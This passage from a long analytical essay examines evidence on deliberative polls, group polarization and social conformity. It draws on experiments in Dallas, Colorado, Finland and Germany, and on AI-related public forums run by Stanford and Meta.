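Fishkin and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter for public consultation if participants' views later revert, because the purpose is to learn what people think when the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and media. This is a fair defence, but the reversion could also mean that the atmosphere in Dallas produced a temporary change, as a few minutes with a chatbot did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. A follow-up survey could help decide between these explanations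 by giving half of the participants a one-page reminder of the arguments on both sides. The reminder should bring back many of the weekend's answers if people had forgotten the arguments, but few if the atmosphere was responsible.

A later event suggests that attitudes can last longer on some topics. *America in One Room*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's follow-up study of a 2023 online event on voting and elections, reports the views of more than 500 participants about three months afterwards.

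| Position | Before | End of event | Three months later | Shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 8 of 15 points |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 10 of 23 |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75% | 92% | 85% | 10 of 17 |
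| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 5 of 9 |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 7 of 7 |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65% | 75% | 74% | 9 of 10 |

After three months, the larger shifts in policy views had shrunk by about half, but almost all of the increase in confidence remained, as it had after Dallas. Republicans accounted for much of the movement. Their opposition to challenges by party representatives rose from 31% to 63% and was still at 59% three months later.

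The lab says the policy changes it reports are significant compared with the control group, but it chose which proposals to include in a short summary of lasting effects. The comparison with the 2019 event is also loose. Three months is much shorter than ten, the second group did not return home during a presidential campaign, and many people probably have weaker views on ballot audits than on immigration.

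### Reading, talking and changing one's mind

Participants in a deliberative poll read a briefing, hear experts and talk to strangers, and any of these could change their answers. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies that separated these components, by Farrar and colleagues in 2010 and Sandefur and colleagues in 2020. People who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that the briefing alone cannot replace the discussion.

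One way to separate the effects of a deliberative poll's components is to survey participants between stages. In 2017, a South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors asked the same people before they had any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of deliberation. This shows how much opinion moved at each stage, but because the stages came in a fixed order, it can't fully separate their effects. The discussion might have changed minds only because people had done the reading, and the reading might have changed more minds if people had had longer to think about it.

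*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses the Korean poll to test whether AI agents could stand in for the participants. Its researchers built 498 agents from people's answers to the first survey, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. The agents matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did. This directly supports the worry that an agent deliberating on someone's behalf may not change its views as she would.

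Assigning people at random is a cleaner way to separate the effects of reading and talking. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) describes a trial in which 961 people took part in one of four kinds of discussion, lasting from two hours to two and a half days, and another 377 were assigned only to read educational materials. If support for a proposal rose from 50% to 54% among the readers and to 62% among those who talked, the discussion would account for 8 points of the second group's 12-point gain. Even this design can't isolate the effect of hearing other people's reasons, because participants also share facts with each other.

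Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used language models to rate 6,232 statements from group discussions at a 2021 online event with 617 participants from American colleges. The models rated whether each statement supported the proposal, whether it offered something new, and how well the speaker justified it. Groups in which people spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further toward it. A rise of half a point in the statements' average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a rise of 0.8 points in the group's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10. The link was stronger where speakers justified their views better, but novelty made no detectable difference.

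If the discussion had worked mainly by spreading information, new points should have mattered. They didn't, which suggests that participants were responding to how people supported their views, as Goyal and colleagues conclude. But the justification rating measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", and a moving story about one person can persuade people of a bad policy as easily as a good one. The study is also observational, so some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in favour of their new view. The link does not come only from people talking themselves into a position, because participants who said nothing about a proposal moved in the same direction as the speakers, though somewhat less.

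These polls mostly ask about policies, and support for a policy depends on both beliefs and values. Someone may stop supporting a bond for every newborn after learning what it would cost, while caring just as much about poor children. In the event on voting, Republicans' support for online registration rose from 30% to 48%, then settled at 38%. Meanwhile, the share who agreed that more opportunities to register lead to more fraud fell from 57% to 41%, then settled at 49%. Both ended 8 points from where they started, which suggests that at least part of the change in policy views came from a change in a factual belief.

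Support for making sure that everyone who wants to vote can do so rose from 75% to 92%, the clearest change on a value in that event. This is hard to interpret, because the statement is as vague as Sidgwick's maxims, and two days of talk about elections would naturally make it seem more important.

Organisers could distinguish changes in belief from changes in values by adding conditional questions to both surveys. For example, they could ask whether a person would support the bonds if they cost half as much as she thinks, or whether she would support online registration if it led to no extra fraud. If these answers stay the same while her support for the policy changes, she has probably changed her beliefs. If these answers change too, she is weighing the considerations differently.

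### Polls about AI

Technology companies now regularly use deliberative polling. Meta worked with Stanford on a 2022 forum about bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), held across 32 countries, and a 2023 forum about generative AI, held across four. Both forums randomly assigned people to deliberate or to answer only the surveys. Goyal and colleagues compared the two groups, and the survey-only group's results are at least as informative as the deliberators'.

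| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| "No opinion" answers before | 7.3% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| "No opinion" answers after | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Pairs of people who stayed in the same order | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |

The last row restates Kendall's rank correlation, τ, as the share of pairs of people who keep their order between the two surveys. A pair keeps its order if the person who was more favourable to a proposal in the first survey is still the more favourable one in the second. This share is (1 + τ) / 2, so it is 50% if the second answers are unrelated to the first and 100% if the order doesn't change. For the typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 among the deliberators and 0.296 in the control group.

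People who only answered the survey twice kept their order just 65% of the time, not far above chance. The paper's statistic on how far extreme answers moved back toward the average implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 to 0.5 between a person's two answers in the control groups, well below the usual threshold of 0.70. Many people had probably never thought about rules for the metaverse before the first survey, so their first reactions could hardly have been stable.

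Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reshuffling after deliberation, of about two or three percentage points, as a sign that people reconsidered, but more careless answers the second time would also have increased reshuffling. Their finding that opinions followed what people said in the groups is better evidence of real change, though it comes from a different event. The clearest result is the fall in "no opinion" answers, since deliberation helped people form a view much more than a retest did.

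Another poll, in October 2025, concerned the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a state law on algorithms that make decisions about things like jobs and housing. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people took part nationwide and 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Gelauff and colleagues list a September 2025 poll on AI policies with 186 participants, presumably the same one. The Colorado groups are too small to detect anything but large effects. If true support for a proposal were 50% in both groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 18 points between them in the second survey. The equivalent gap for the national groups is about 9 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow these margins, but not by much if the answers are as unsteady as those in Meta's forums.

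The following month, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on it. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if users had safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms rather than make assumptions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither account gives the percentages that would show how far opinion moved. The lab has announced a larger forum for 2026.

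These online events are much shorter than the weekend in Dallas. The schedule for the AI agents forum included two and a half hours of small-group discussion. The platform recorded 903 hours of participation, or an average of at most 1.8 hours for each of the 503 people. This may be enough to raise considerations that people had missed, but it leaves little time to return to an argument after thinking about it.

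Drop-out is another weakness. In an Indian poll on AI described in Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*, only 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the second survey. Comparing the same people before and after prevents drop-out from looking like a change of opinion. But the results then describe only the 48% who stayed, who may be more interested in AI or more patient than the rest, so they are no longer good evidence of what the whole public would think.

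A company that sponsors a poll can influence its outcome by helping to choose the questions, and checking the briefing for balance will not reveal what was left out. For example, a forum might collect thoughtful answers about when an AI agent should ask for approval but never ask who should pay when it makes an expensive mistake. *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines the purpose, organisation and results of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

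For the AI agents forum, academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing, and some of them also answered participants' questions as experts. One of the groups was the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it was a partner of the forum. CIP may still have done the job well, but a critic with no part in the event would have been a stronger check. The findings include caution about medical and financial agents, which a company selling them would not have hoped for, and the conclusion that the public needs more education about AI agents, which is much more convenient for such a company.

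Sponsors could reduce the suspicion fairly easily by letting critics write half of the questions and half of the briefing, and by publishing every result, including the control group's. They could also announce before the poll which product decisions depend on it, so that outsiders could check whether the companies acted on answers they disliked.

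## Group polarization

When people who lean the same way discuss something, they usually end up leaning further. Psychologists call this group polarization, and it is why deliberative polls mix people of different views. A single group can polarize in this sense even if nobody in it disagrees, whereas newspapers use "polarization" for two camps moving apart.

### From risky choices to attitudes

Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* traces the finding to a 1961 master's thesis by James Stoner, who reported that groups chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Other researchers confirmed this "risky shift" but also found that groups do not always become riskier. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni studied attitudes instead of risks, with about 140 boys from French secondary schools. On the whole the boys approved of President de Gaulle and disapproved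 of Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after discussion.

Group polarization was surprising because earlier research on conformity suggested that groups pull their members toward a moderate average. In one well-known experiment, people had to say which lines were the same length. But few people care about the length of a line, and according to the reference publisher EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni concluded that groups polarize when the subject matters to their members. Most value endorsements would concern subjects that matter to the people discussing them.

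Cass Sunstein's *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002) draws on research from more than a dozen countries. In one example, white Americans were asked whether white racism was responsible for the conditions African Americans faced in cities. After discussion, groups inclined to racial prejudice gave a firmer no, and the other groups gave a firmer yes. The groups moved in opposite directions, so discussion can't have brought them all closer to the right answer.

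### Measuring the shift

A researcher measures group polarization by asking each member to mark a position on a scale, letting the group talk, and asking again. If the average was x̄₀ before the discussion and x̄₁ after it, then

$$\text{shift} = s\,(\bar x_1 - \bar x_0)$$

where *s* is +1 if the first average was above the midpoint of the scale and −1 if it was below. Suppose six people start at 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and finish at 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9. Their average rises from 7 to 8, so the shift is +1. A group that moved from 3 to 2 would have the same shift. Nobody in the first group ended up further out than its most extreme member had been at the start, because the comparison is with the average.

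Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, notes that "extreme" in these experiments refers only to a position on the scale, not to any outside or moral standard. A group in a slave-owning society that leaned toward abolition would count as polarized if discussion made its members firmer abolitionists.

Sunstein also distinguishes a group's joint decision from the answers its members give privately afterwards. Some researchers call a change in the joint decision a "choice shift" and reserve "group polarization" for a change in the private answers. Choice shifts can be large. In a study of punitive damages by Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, 27% of juries awarded at least as much as their most generous juror had wanted before deliberating. But a juror can go along with an award she still thinks is too high, so private answers are better evidence of what people endorse.

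Studies without a control group can also easily underestimate the shift. Researchers often pick participants for their strong views, so regression to the mean should make the participants' second answers milder. If a group's average doesn't change, discussion may have offset this effect.

### Pooling arguments

Psychologists have two main explanations of group polarization, and Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* describes both as having held up over time. One is that people respond to the arguments they hear, and a group that leans one way mostly hears arguments for that side.

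Suppose a school is thinking of banning phones, and there are twelve equally good arguments, six for a ban (1 to 6) and six against it (a to f). Six parents meet to discuss it. Each knows three of the arguments and rates the ban by the number she knows for it minus the number she knows against it.

| Parent | Knows for | Knows against | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 | a | +1 | +4 |
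| Ben | 3, 4 | a | +1 | +4 |
| Carla | 5, 6 | b | +1 | +4 |
| Dev | 1, 3 | b | +1 | +4 |
| Eve | 2, 5 | a | +1 | +4 |
| Finn | 4 | a, b | −1 | +4 |

Between them, the parents know all six arguments for the ban but only two against it. Once they have shared everything, each parent's rating is +4, up from an average of 0.67. Finn opposed the ban before the discussion and firmly supports it afterward. Everyone drew the right conclusion from the arguments they had heard, and nobody lied, showed off or gave in to pressure.

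At another school, five parents lean against the ban and one leans for it, so by the same arithmetic everyone there ends at −4. The two groups' averages were 1.3 points apart before the discussions and 8 points apart afterwards, although the same twelve arguments were available to both. If all twelve parents had met together, they would have heard every argument and finished at 0.

Ana could correct for some of this. She knew that most of the others had already leaned her way before the discussion, so she should have expected to hear more arguments for the ban, however good the case against it was. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg et al., 2018), a Swedish-language paper on discussions among like-minded Finns, describes how members of such groups instead tend to treat what they hear as if it represented a range of views.

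### Learning where others stand

The second explanation, social comparison, doesn't depend on members exchanging arguments. People have an idea of how their views compare with others', and they adjust their views when they learn what others think. A woman rates her support for stricter gun laws at 7 out of 10. She supposes most people are at about 5, so she sees herself as more committed than most. Then she joins a group whose other members are also at 7. To stay two points above the average, she would have to move to 9. If the others see themselves the same way, they will move up too, and the group's average will rise even though they can't all end up above it.

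Sunstein (2002) also attributes polarization to confidence. People become more confident in a view when they learn that others share it, and more confident people tend to take more extreme positions. He cites experiments by Robert Baron and colleagues in which people's views became more extreme simply because they heard that others shared them. Those participants heard no new arguments, so arguments can't fully explain polarization.

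*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tests the explanations against each other more directly, in two experiments with 455 undergraduates. The researchers formed groups that each contained two opposed subgroups. If people mainly want to stand out in the direction their own side values, discussion should push the subgroups further apart. If they mainly respond to arguments, the subgroups should move closer, because each side hears points it had not considered. The subgroups moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

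In the experiments, the subgroups converged less on popular topics. The argument explanation predicts this, since people have already heard most of the arguments about those topics. In the phone example, if every parent had already known all eight arguments, they would all have started at +4 and the meeting would have changed nothing. The result also counts against the possibility that the gap closed because people were moving toward the average of the room, since it's less clear why a wish to fit in would be weaker on a popular topic.

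Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that repeating one's own view is another cause of polarization. They varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often she heard the others talk about it. Repeating a view made people's positions more extreme, especially in groups whose members reused each other's arguments. This fits the choice-blindness experiments, in which explaining an answer strengthened it even when it wasn't the answer the person had given. The finding complicates using discussion to test endorsements, because discussion asks people to state their views, often several times.

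In a 1986 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, Daniel Isenberg concluded that arguments and social comparison work together to polarize groups, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. If so, much of the shift comes from people responding sensibly to a lopsided sample of arguments.

### Liberals and conservatives in Colorado

*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports a well-known experiment on political discussion among like-minded people, conducted with 63 citizens in Colorado. Participants who called themselves liberals came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and those who called themselves conservatives came from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals and conservatives met separately, in small groups, to discuss an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for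 same-sex couples. Participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Both changes showed up in people's anonymous answers as well as in what they said to each other.

The anonymous answers make it less likely that people were merely agreeing in public, but people may still have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said in front of others. They also answered straight after the discussion, so their answers can't show whether the shift lasted.

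The experiment had only 63 participants, in about ten groups of six, and its effective sample was smaller still because the members of a group are no longer independent of one another after a discussion. If their answers correlate at 0.3, the standard correction divides the sample by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 25 independent people. Asking them about three issues adds little, since a persuasive speaker may affect all three. Because any one group may or may not polarize on any one issue, *Deliberative Distortions?* analyses 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue.

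A larger limitation is that every group was like-minded, and none had a balanced briefing, discussion rules or a moderator. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same people would have shifted in mixed groups, or in like-minded groups with better procedures. But regression to the mean can't explain why they became more extreme, because it would have moved them toward the middle.

### Like-minded groups with rules

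Political scientists in Finland tested both of the missing comparisons. In 2012 they ran an experiment on immigration in the region of Turku, which went as follows:

1. They posted a survey to 12,000 randomly chosen adults, of whom 4,681 answered. Fourteen questions gave each person a score from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most favourable).
2. They dropped people near the middle and divided the rest into opponents and supporters.
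3. Volunteers from each side went at random into like-minded groups, mixed groups with four people from each side, or a control group that only filled in surveys.
4. Everyone who came heard a short factual briefing and then talked for about three hours in groups of roughly eight. A moderator read out rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons, and stepped in only if someone dominated, fell silent, or the conversation stalled.
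5. Participants answered the same questions at the end of the day and again three weeks later.

The discussions had 207 participants and the control group had 369. The last column of the table subtracts the change in the control group, where scores rose by 0.49 among opponents and fell by 0.51 among supporters.

| Who, and in what kind of group | People | Score before | Change by the end of the day | Change compared with the control group |
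|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, mixed | 44 | 4.33 | +1.8 | about +1.3 |
| Opponents, like-minded | 42 | 5.05 | +0.67 | about +0.2 |
| Supporters, mixed | 44 | – | none to speak of | about +0.5 |
| Supporters, like-minded | 77 | – | small rise | more than +0.5 |

The Finnish researchers found no systematic polarization. Opponents who talked only to other opponents became more favourable to immigration, the reverse of what happened in Colorado. Three weeks later, their score had risen by 1.1 in total, and 11 of the 42 had crossed to the favourable side of the scale, compared with 13 of the 44 opponents in mixed groups. No supporter had become an opponent by the end of the discussion day.

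The control group weakens the evidence that discussion polarized opponents, but supporters who took part in a discussion did polarize somewhat relative to it. By the end of the day, opponents in like-minded groups had moved only slightly more than opponents in the control group, who had stayed at home and answered surveys. The further rise over the next three weeks can't be compared with the control group, which did not answer the last survey. Supporters in the control group drifted toward the middle, while those who took part in a discussion held their position or moved further out. In like-minded groups, only the supporters who had learned little about immigration during the day became more extreme.

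In the mixed groups, opponents of immigration moved a long way toward the supporters, who did not move. The opponents may have heard better arguments, but the briefing left out politically controversial subjects, including statistics on crime and unemployment, which may matter most to people who oppose immigration. Some may also have been reluctant to voice harsh opinions in a moderated discussion on a university campus. The researchers suggest that discussion rules weaken arguments that rest on prejudice, since people find these hard to justify to others. That would be a good reason for people to change their minds, but the same rules could also keep them from raising legitimate worries that they can't put politely.

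One way to judge whether opinions changed for the wrong reasons is to see who changed them. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, compared the participants in the immigration experiment whose views became more extreme with those whose views became more moderate. The two kinds of participant did not differ in social background, thinking or emotions. Lindell and colleagues dispute the common assumption that moderation is a good outcome of discussion and polarization a suspicious one.

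The immigration experiment had no like-minded groups without rules, so it can't show whether the rules affected polarization in such groups. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports a later Finnish experiment that made this comparison. Researchers sorted people into like-minded groups by their attitude to a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned the groups to talk with or without deliberative rules, some in person and some online. Only the groups without rules polarized.

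Lindell and colleagues describe what looks like the face-to-face part of the same experiment, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as separate confirmations. In 2014, 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland. The issue was contested, since 73% of Finnish speakers in the recruitment survey wanted Swedish lessons at school to be voluntary. Half of the groups had a moderator and rules that asked people to give reasons, listen and stay open to other views. In a like-minded group, a moderator is also supposed to encourage people to criticise their own arguments and remember that people outside the group disagree. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the groups without rules or a moderator, but the rules and moderator could prevent this.

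This is the strongest evidence that procedure matters, because the rules were assigned at random. It doesn't show whether the rules, the moderator or both made the difference, since they were introduced together. Organisers would want to know which, because a printed page of rules is much cheaper than a trained moderator for every eight people.

It may also be easier to prevent polarization among Finnish volunteers who have just met than in the groups people actually belong to. Sunstein (2000) reports that groups with a strong shared identity, such as party members, shift more than juries or strangers in an experiment, and that groups which keep meeting without hearing other views are especially likely to shift far. Participants in the immigration experiment did not know whether their group was like-minded, whereas members of a congregation or union branch know this well and meet repeatedly.

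### What the room contributes

Suppose the woman in the online study, who said yes, discusses her answer with seven other people, six of whom also said yes. She comes out surer of it, and the one person who had said no has changed sides. If all seven had said no at the start, a similar discussion might well have produced eight firm noes, including hers. Discussion among like-minded people strengthens good and bad endorsements alike, so in Bayes' rule the stronger, more widely shared endorsement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the value is wise.

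Choosing people at random does not prevent group polarization, because a random group usually leans the same way as the public. If 70% of a population says yes, about 81% of randomly formed groups of eight will have a yes majority, 14% will be evenly split and only 6% will have a no majority. If discussion then pushes each group further toward its own majority, the overall figure will rise above 70%. Researchers could easily mistake this rise for the public moving toward yes after careful thought, when discussion had simply enlarged the starting majority.

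Sunstein (2000) observes that groups in deliberative polls do not polarize, "at least not systematically", and attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive material on each side. In the phone example, a briefing that listed all twelve arguments would have kept both schools' parents at 0. A briefing can supply arguments that nobody in the room knows, but not arguments that its writers have not thought of, and it does not address social comparison.

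Like-minded groups can still be useful. Sunstein points out that people in mixed groups tend to give the least weight to low-status members, who often stay quiet. Some good ideas would never develop if the people who held them could not first talk among themselves. Residents of a care home might work out what they value about privacy much better without the staff present. Their agreement would still be weak evidence for their view, but they could then explain the view clearly to people who do not share it.

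An organiser could measure how much a group's makeup affects its members' answers by adapting the test that uses opposite advocates. She would randomly assign half of the people who said yes to groups where most others also said yes, and half to groups where most others said no, with the same briefing and rules for every group. If 90% kept their answer in the mostly-yes groups but only 50% did in the mostly-no groups, the group's makeup would account for the 40-point difference, and a high survival rate in the mostly-yes groups would be very weak evidence of endorsement.

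## Whether discussion makes people conform

If endorsements survive discussion at different rates in mostly-yes and mostly-no groups, the cause could be the arguments people heard, learning where the others stood, or dissenters finding it easier to say nothing. An observer would see the same agreement in each case.

Suppose the woman in the online study discusses one of the stories with seven other people. She and five others think the person in the story became wiser, and two men think he didn't. After an hour, nobody objects any more. The table gives four explanations.

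| What happened to the two men | What the group hears | Their private answer that evening | Their private answer a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason persuaded them | Yes | Yes | Probably yes, if they remember the reason |
| They took the others' agreement as evidence | Yes | Yes | Either, depending on whom they have talked to since |
| They went along to avoid friction | Yes | No | No |
| They kept quiet | Nothing | No | No |

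Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people take others' agreement as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they go along to be accepted. Private answers reveal normative conformity and silent disagreement, because people who went along or kept quiet in the group would still write their real answer. But private answers can't distinguish someone persuaded by a good reason from someone swayed only by how many others agreed. Asking again after a delay helps only a little, since the person who was persuaded may have forgotten the reason by then. A better test adds a comparison group whose members see how the others voted but hear no reasons. If the vote count alone changes 20% of answers and a full discussion changes 25%, the reasons have added little.

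Researchers also measure the spread of opinion within a group. A fall in spread after discussion is called homogenization, and its size is

$$H = s_1 - s_2$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the members' answers before and after. Suppose six people rate a value at 3, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9, and each then moves halfway toward the group's average of 6. The standard deviation falls from 1.8 to 0.9, so the group looks twice as united. The average is still 6, and nobody has learned anything except where the others stood. But a good argument can also narrow the spread, and an argument that convinces only half of the group can widen it. Homogenization is therefore a reason to look for conformity and not a proof of it.

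Silence affects the other members too. Sunstein (2000) quotes a passage about groups whose members become more reluctant, as a consensus forms, to mention information that might contradict it. Someone who changes her mind in such a group may be responding to reasons, like the parents who discussed the phone ban, but without hearing the opposing reasons that other members have kept to themselves.

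### A majority's answers without its reasons

In Solomon Asch's experiment, participants judged the length of lines in a room with actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook, participants went along with the actors on 37% of those trials, although people who judged the lines alone were right 99% of the time. According to the same textbook, people who conform may not have changed their opinion in any lasting way.

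Kundu and Cummins used a similar procedure with moral dilemmas. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes their finding that the majority could lead people to accept acts normally thought wrong or to reject acts normally thought permissible. Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska later moved the procedure to Zoom. They had 120 people answer sacrificial dilemmas either alone or in a video meeting with strangers whom the researchers had told what to say. People conformed over video too, on half of the dilemmas individually and on all of them combined.

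In these experiments participants could see or hear the people they disagreed with. *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (Bostyn and Roets, 2016) reports two studies without that contact. Participants read trolley dilemmas and chose between the answer with the better outcome and the answer that keeps to a moral rule. Some also saw what percentage of earlier participants had supposedly chosen each answer, but the figures were invented. Participants who saw a majority for keeping to the rule followed the majority, but those who saw a majority for the better outcome answered much like participants who had seen no percentages.

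Bostyn and Roets thought people were shifting their answers strategically. Keshmirian's thesis collects evidence that would fit this, since people place more trust in someone who keeps to moral rules and are readier to choose him as a partner. That gives people more reason to join a majority that upholds a rule than one that breaks it. But Bostyn and Roets asked for judgments only after showing the percentages, so they could compare groups but couldn't see whether any individual changed their answer. *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* sets out a plan to repeat the study with 720 adults in the UK, who would judge each of the same ten dilemmas before and after seeing the fake percentages. With both answers, the researchers could also check whether the people who conform were already close to switching sides.

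The evidence is mixed on whether such changes reach people's private views. Keshmirian describes a 2019 study by Cornwell and colleagues in which people who followed a publicly announced majority generally changed their private attitudes as well. In a 2018 study by Rom and Conway, people shifted their public answers toward what an imaginary observer favoured, but not their private ones. This may be because a majority's view is some evidence about what is right, while a single observer's preference is mostly information about how to please that observer.

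By one description, 89% of losing participants in the moral graph trial endorsed the winning value, but they did so after seeing where other people's votes had placed it. Nobody ran a comparison in which people saw the same two values without the result, so a good deal of that agreement may be deference.

### Groups that had to agree

Seeing a percentage is a thin kind of social contact. The main experiment in Keshmirian's thesis, which also appeared as Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, let people talk. The 73 participants, all native German speakers, came in 16 groups of four or five. They went through 16 stories in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Half were sacrificial dilemmas from earlier research. The others were closer to ordinary life, and nobody had to be killed in them. Someone lies to collect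 money for people in need, for example, or says nothing about the infidelity of a friend's partner. Participants rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 to 7, in three stages:

1. Each participant rated all 16 stories alone.
2. The group discussed eight of them, for up to three minutes each, and had to agree on one rating.
3. Each participant rated all 16 again alone.

The groups' ratings were more approving than the private ones. The odds of a more approving rating were about 45% higher in the group than alone. But the shift vanished as soon as people answered by themselves again. Their second private ratings matched their first, and it made no difference whether the group had discussed the story. The statistical analysis found the data about 16 times more likely if private ratings had not changed than if they had. (A technical fault lost some of the first six groups' ratings, but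 the result was the same without those groups.)

Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) lists the published paper's highlights, including the conclusion that individuals consented to a group judgment that they did not necessarily accept themselves. This is normative conformity in the table above, and it means that a group's stated judgment may not reflect its members' views.

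The conclusion is probably right, though the experiment is less decisive than it sounds. Participants gave their second private rating in the same session and had 30 seconds for each story, so some may have remembered their first rating and repeated it. That would hide a real change of mind as easily as retest noise. The estimate of no change is also uncertain enough that discussion could have moved private ratings by up to about a third of the size of the group effect. And because people had to give a joint rating for every story they discussed, the experiment can't show whether the discussion or the demand for a joint rating produced the shift. A group that talked for three minutes and then rated privately, with no joint rating, would have answered that question.

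Keshmirian considered three explanations for why groups approved more of rule-breaking than individuals did. If people had wanted to look principled in front of each other, groups should have approved less, but they did not. If discussion had produced better reasoning in favour of the rule-breakers, private ratings should have risen too, but they did not. The remaining explanation is that breaking a rule feels less stressful in a group because responsibility is shared. The published highlights support it, since groups reported less stress than individuals after judging the dilemmas. On this explanation, approval would fall once people considered the question alone and the stress returned.

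*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) attributes the human shift to something else, a heightened sensitivity to the outcomes of a decision. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* takes up the same question with a computational model that separates sensitivity to outcomes from other possible causes. The explanations matter here because one is much more respectable than the other. Paying more attention to how many people benefit could be an improvement, and feeling less responsible is hardly ever one. If attention to outcomes had been the whole story, though, it is odd that none of it survived the walk from the shared screen to the private tablet. (Language models also accept more violations when they discuss personal dilemmas in pairs or threes, but apparently for reasons different from people's, which is one more ground for not letting AI agents deliberate in people's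 place.)

### Twenty-one deliberative polls

Participants in deliberative polls have more time than the three minutes Keshmirian's participants had, and they are briefed and not told to agree. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn examined whether these polls still produce conformity. They studied 21 polls: eleven in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. Sixteen took place face to face and five online. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and covered 139 policy issues. Each group discussed several issues, which gives 2,601 group-issue pairs.

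For each pairing, Luskin and colleagues put the members' attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three changes. Homogenization is *H*, as above. Polarization is the shift in the group's average away from the midpoint. The third, which they call domination, is

$$D = R\,(\bar A_2 - \bar A_1)$$

where *Ā*₁ and *Ā*₂ are the group's average attitude before and after, and *R* is +1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. *D* is positive when the whole group moves toward the position that its advantaged members held at the start. Luskin and colleagues defined advantage in four ways: being a man, having more education than the median participant, having a higher income, and all three together.

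The test by Luskin and colleagues contrasts two ways that discussion can change attitudes. If people mostly seek approval and avoid disagreement, a group's attitudes should usually converge, become more extreme on average and move toward those of its advantaged members. If people mostly weigh the merits, they should move toward the attitude they would hold with unlimited information and time to think. Nobody can observe that attitude. But getting closer to it need not always narrow the range of views in a group or make the average more extreme, because some people arrive with views that partisan media have made too extreme, and others start near the middle because they have never thought about the issue. The researchers therefore expected each change to occur about half the time if people weighed the merits.

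| Change within the group | Share of the 2,601 pairings in which it occurred | Average size (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Movement toward the advantaged members' starting position | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Opinions within groups became more alike somewhat more often than not, but only very slightly. In a group of twenty, the average change was smaller than if two people had each moved a tenth of the scale toward the middle of the group. Polarization and domination were both slightly less common than their opposites.

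This is not because people kept their first answers. The average participant's answer moved by 0.2, a fifth of the scale. Much of that could be noise, as in Meta's forums, but the whole sample's average attitude also moved by 0.09 on a typical issue, and noise would mostly cancel out across a few hundred people.

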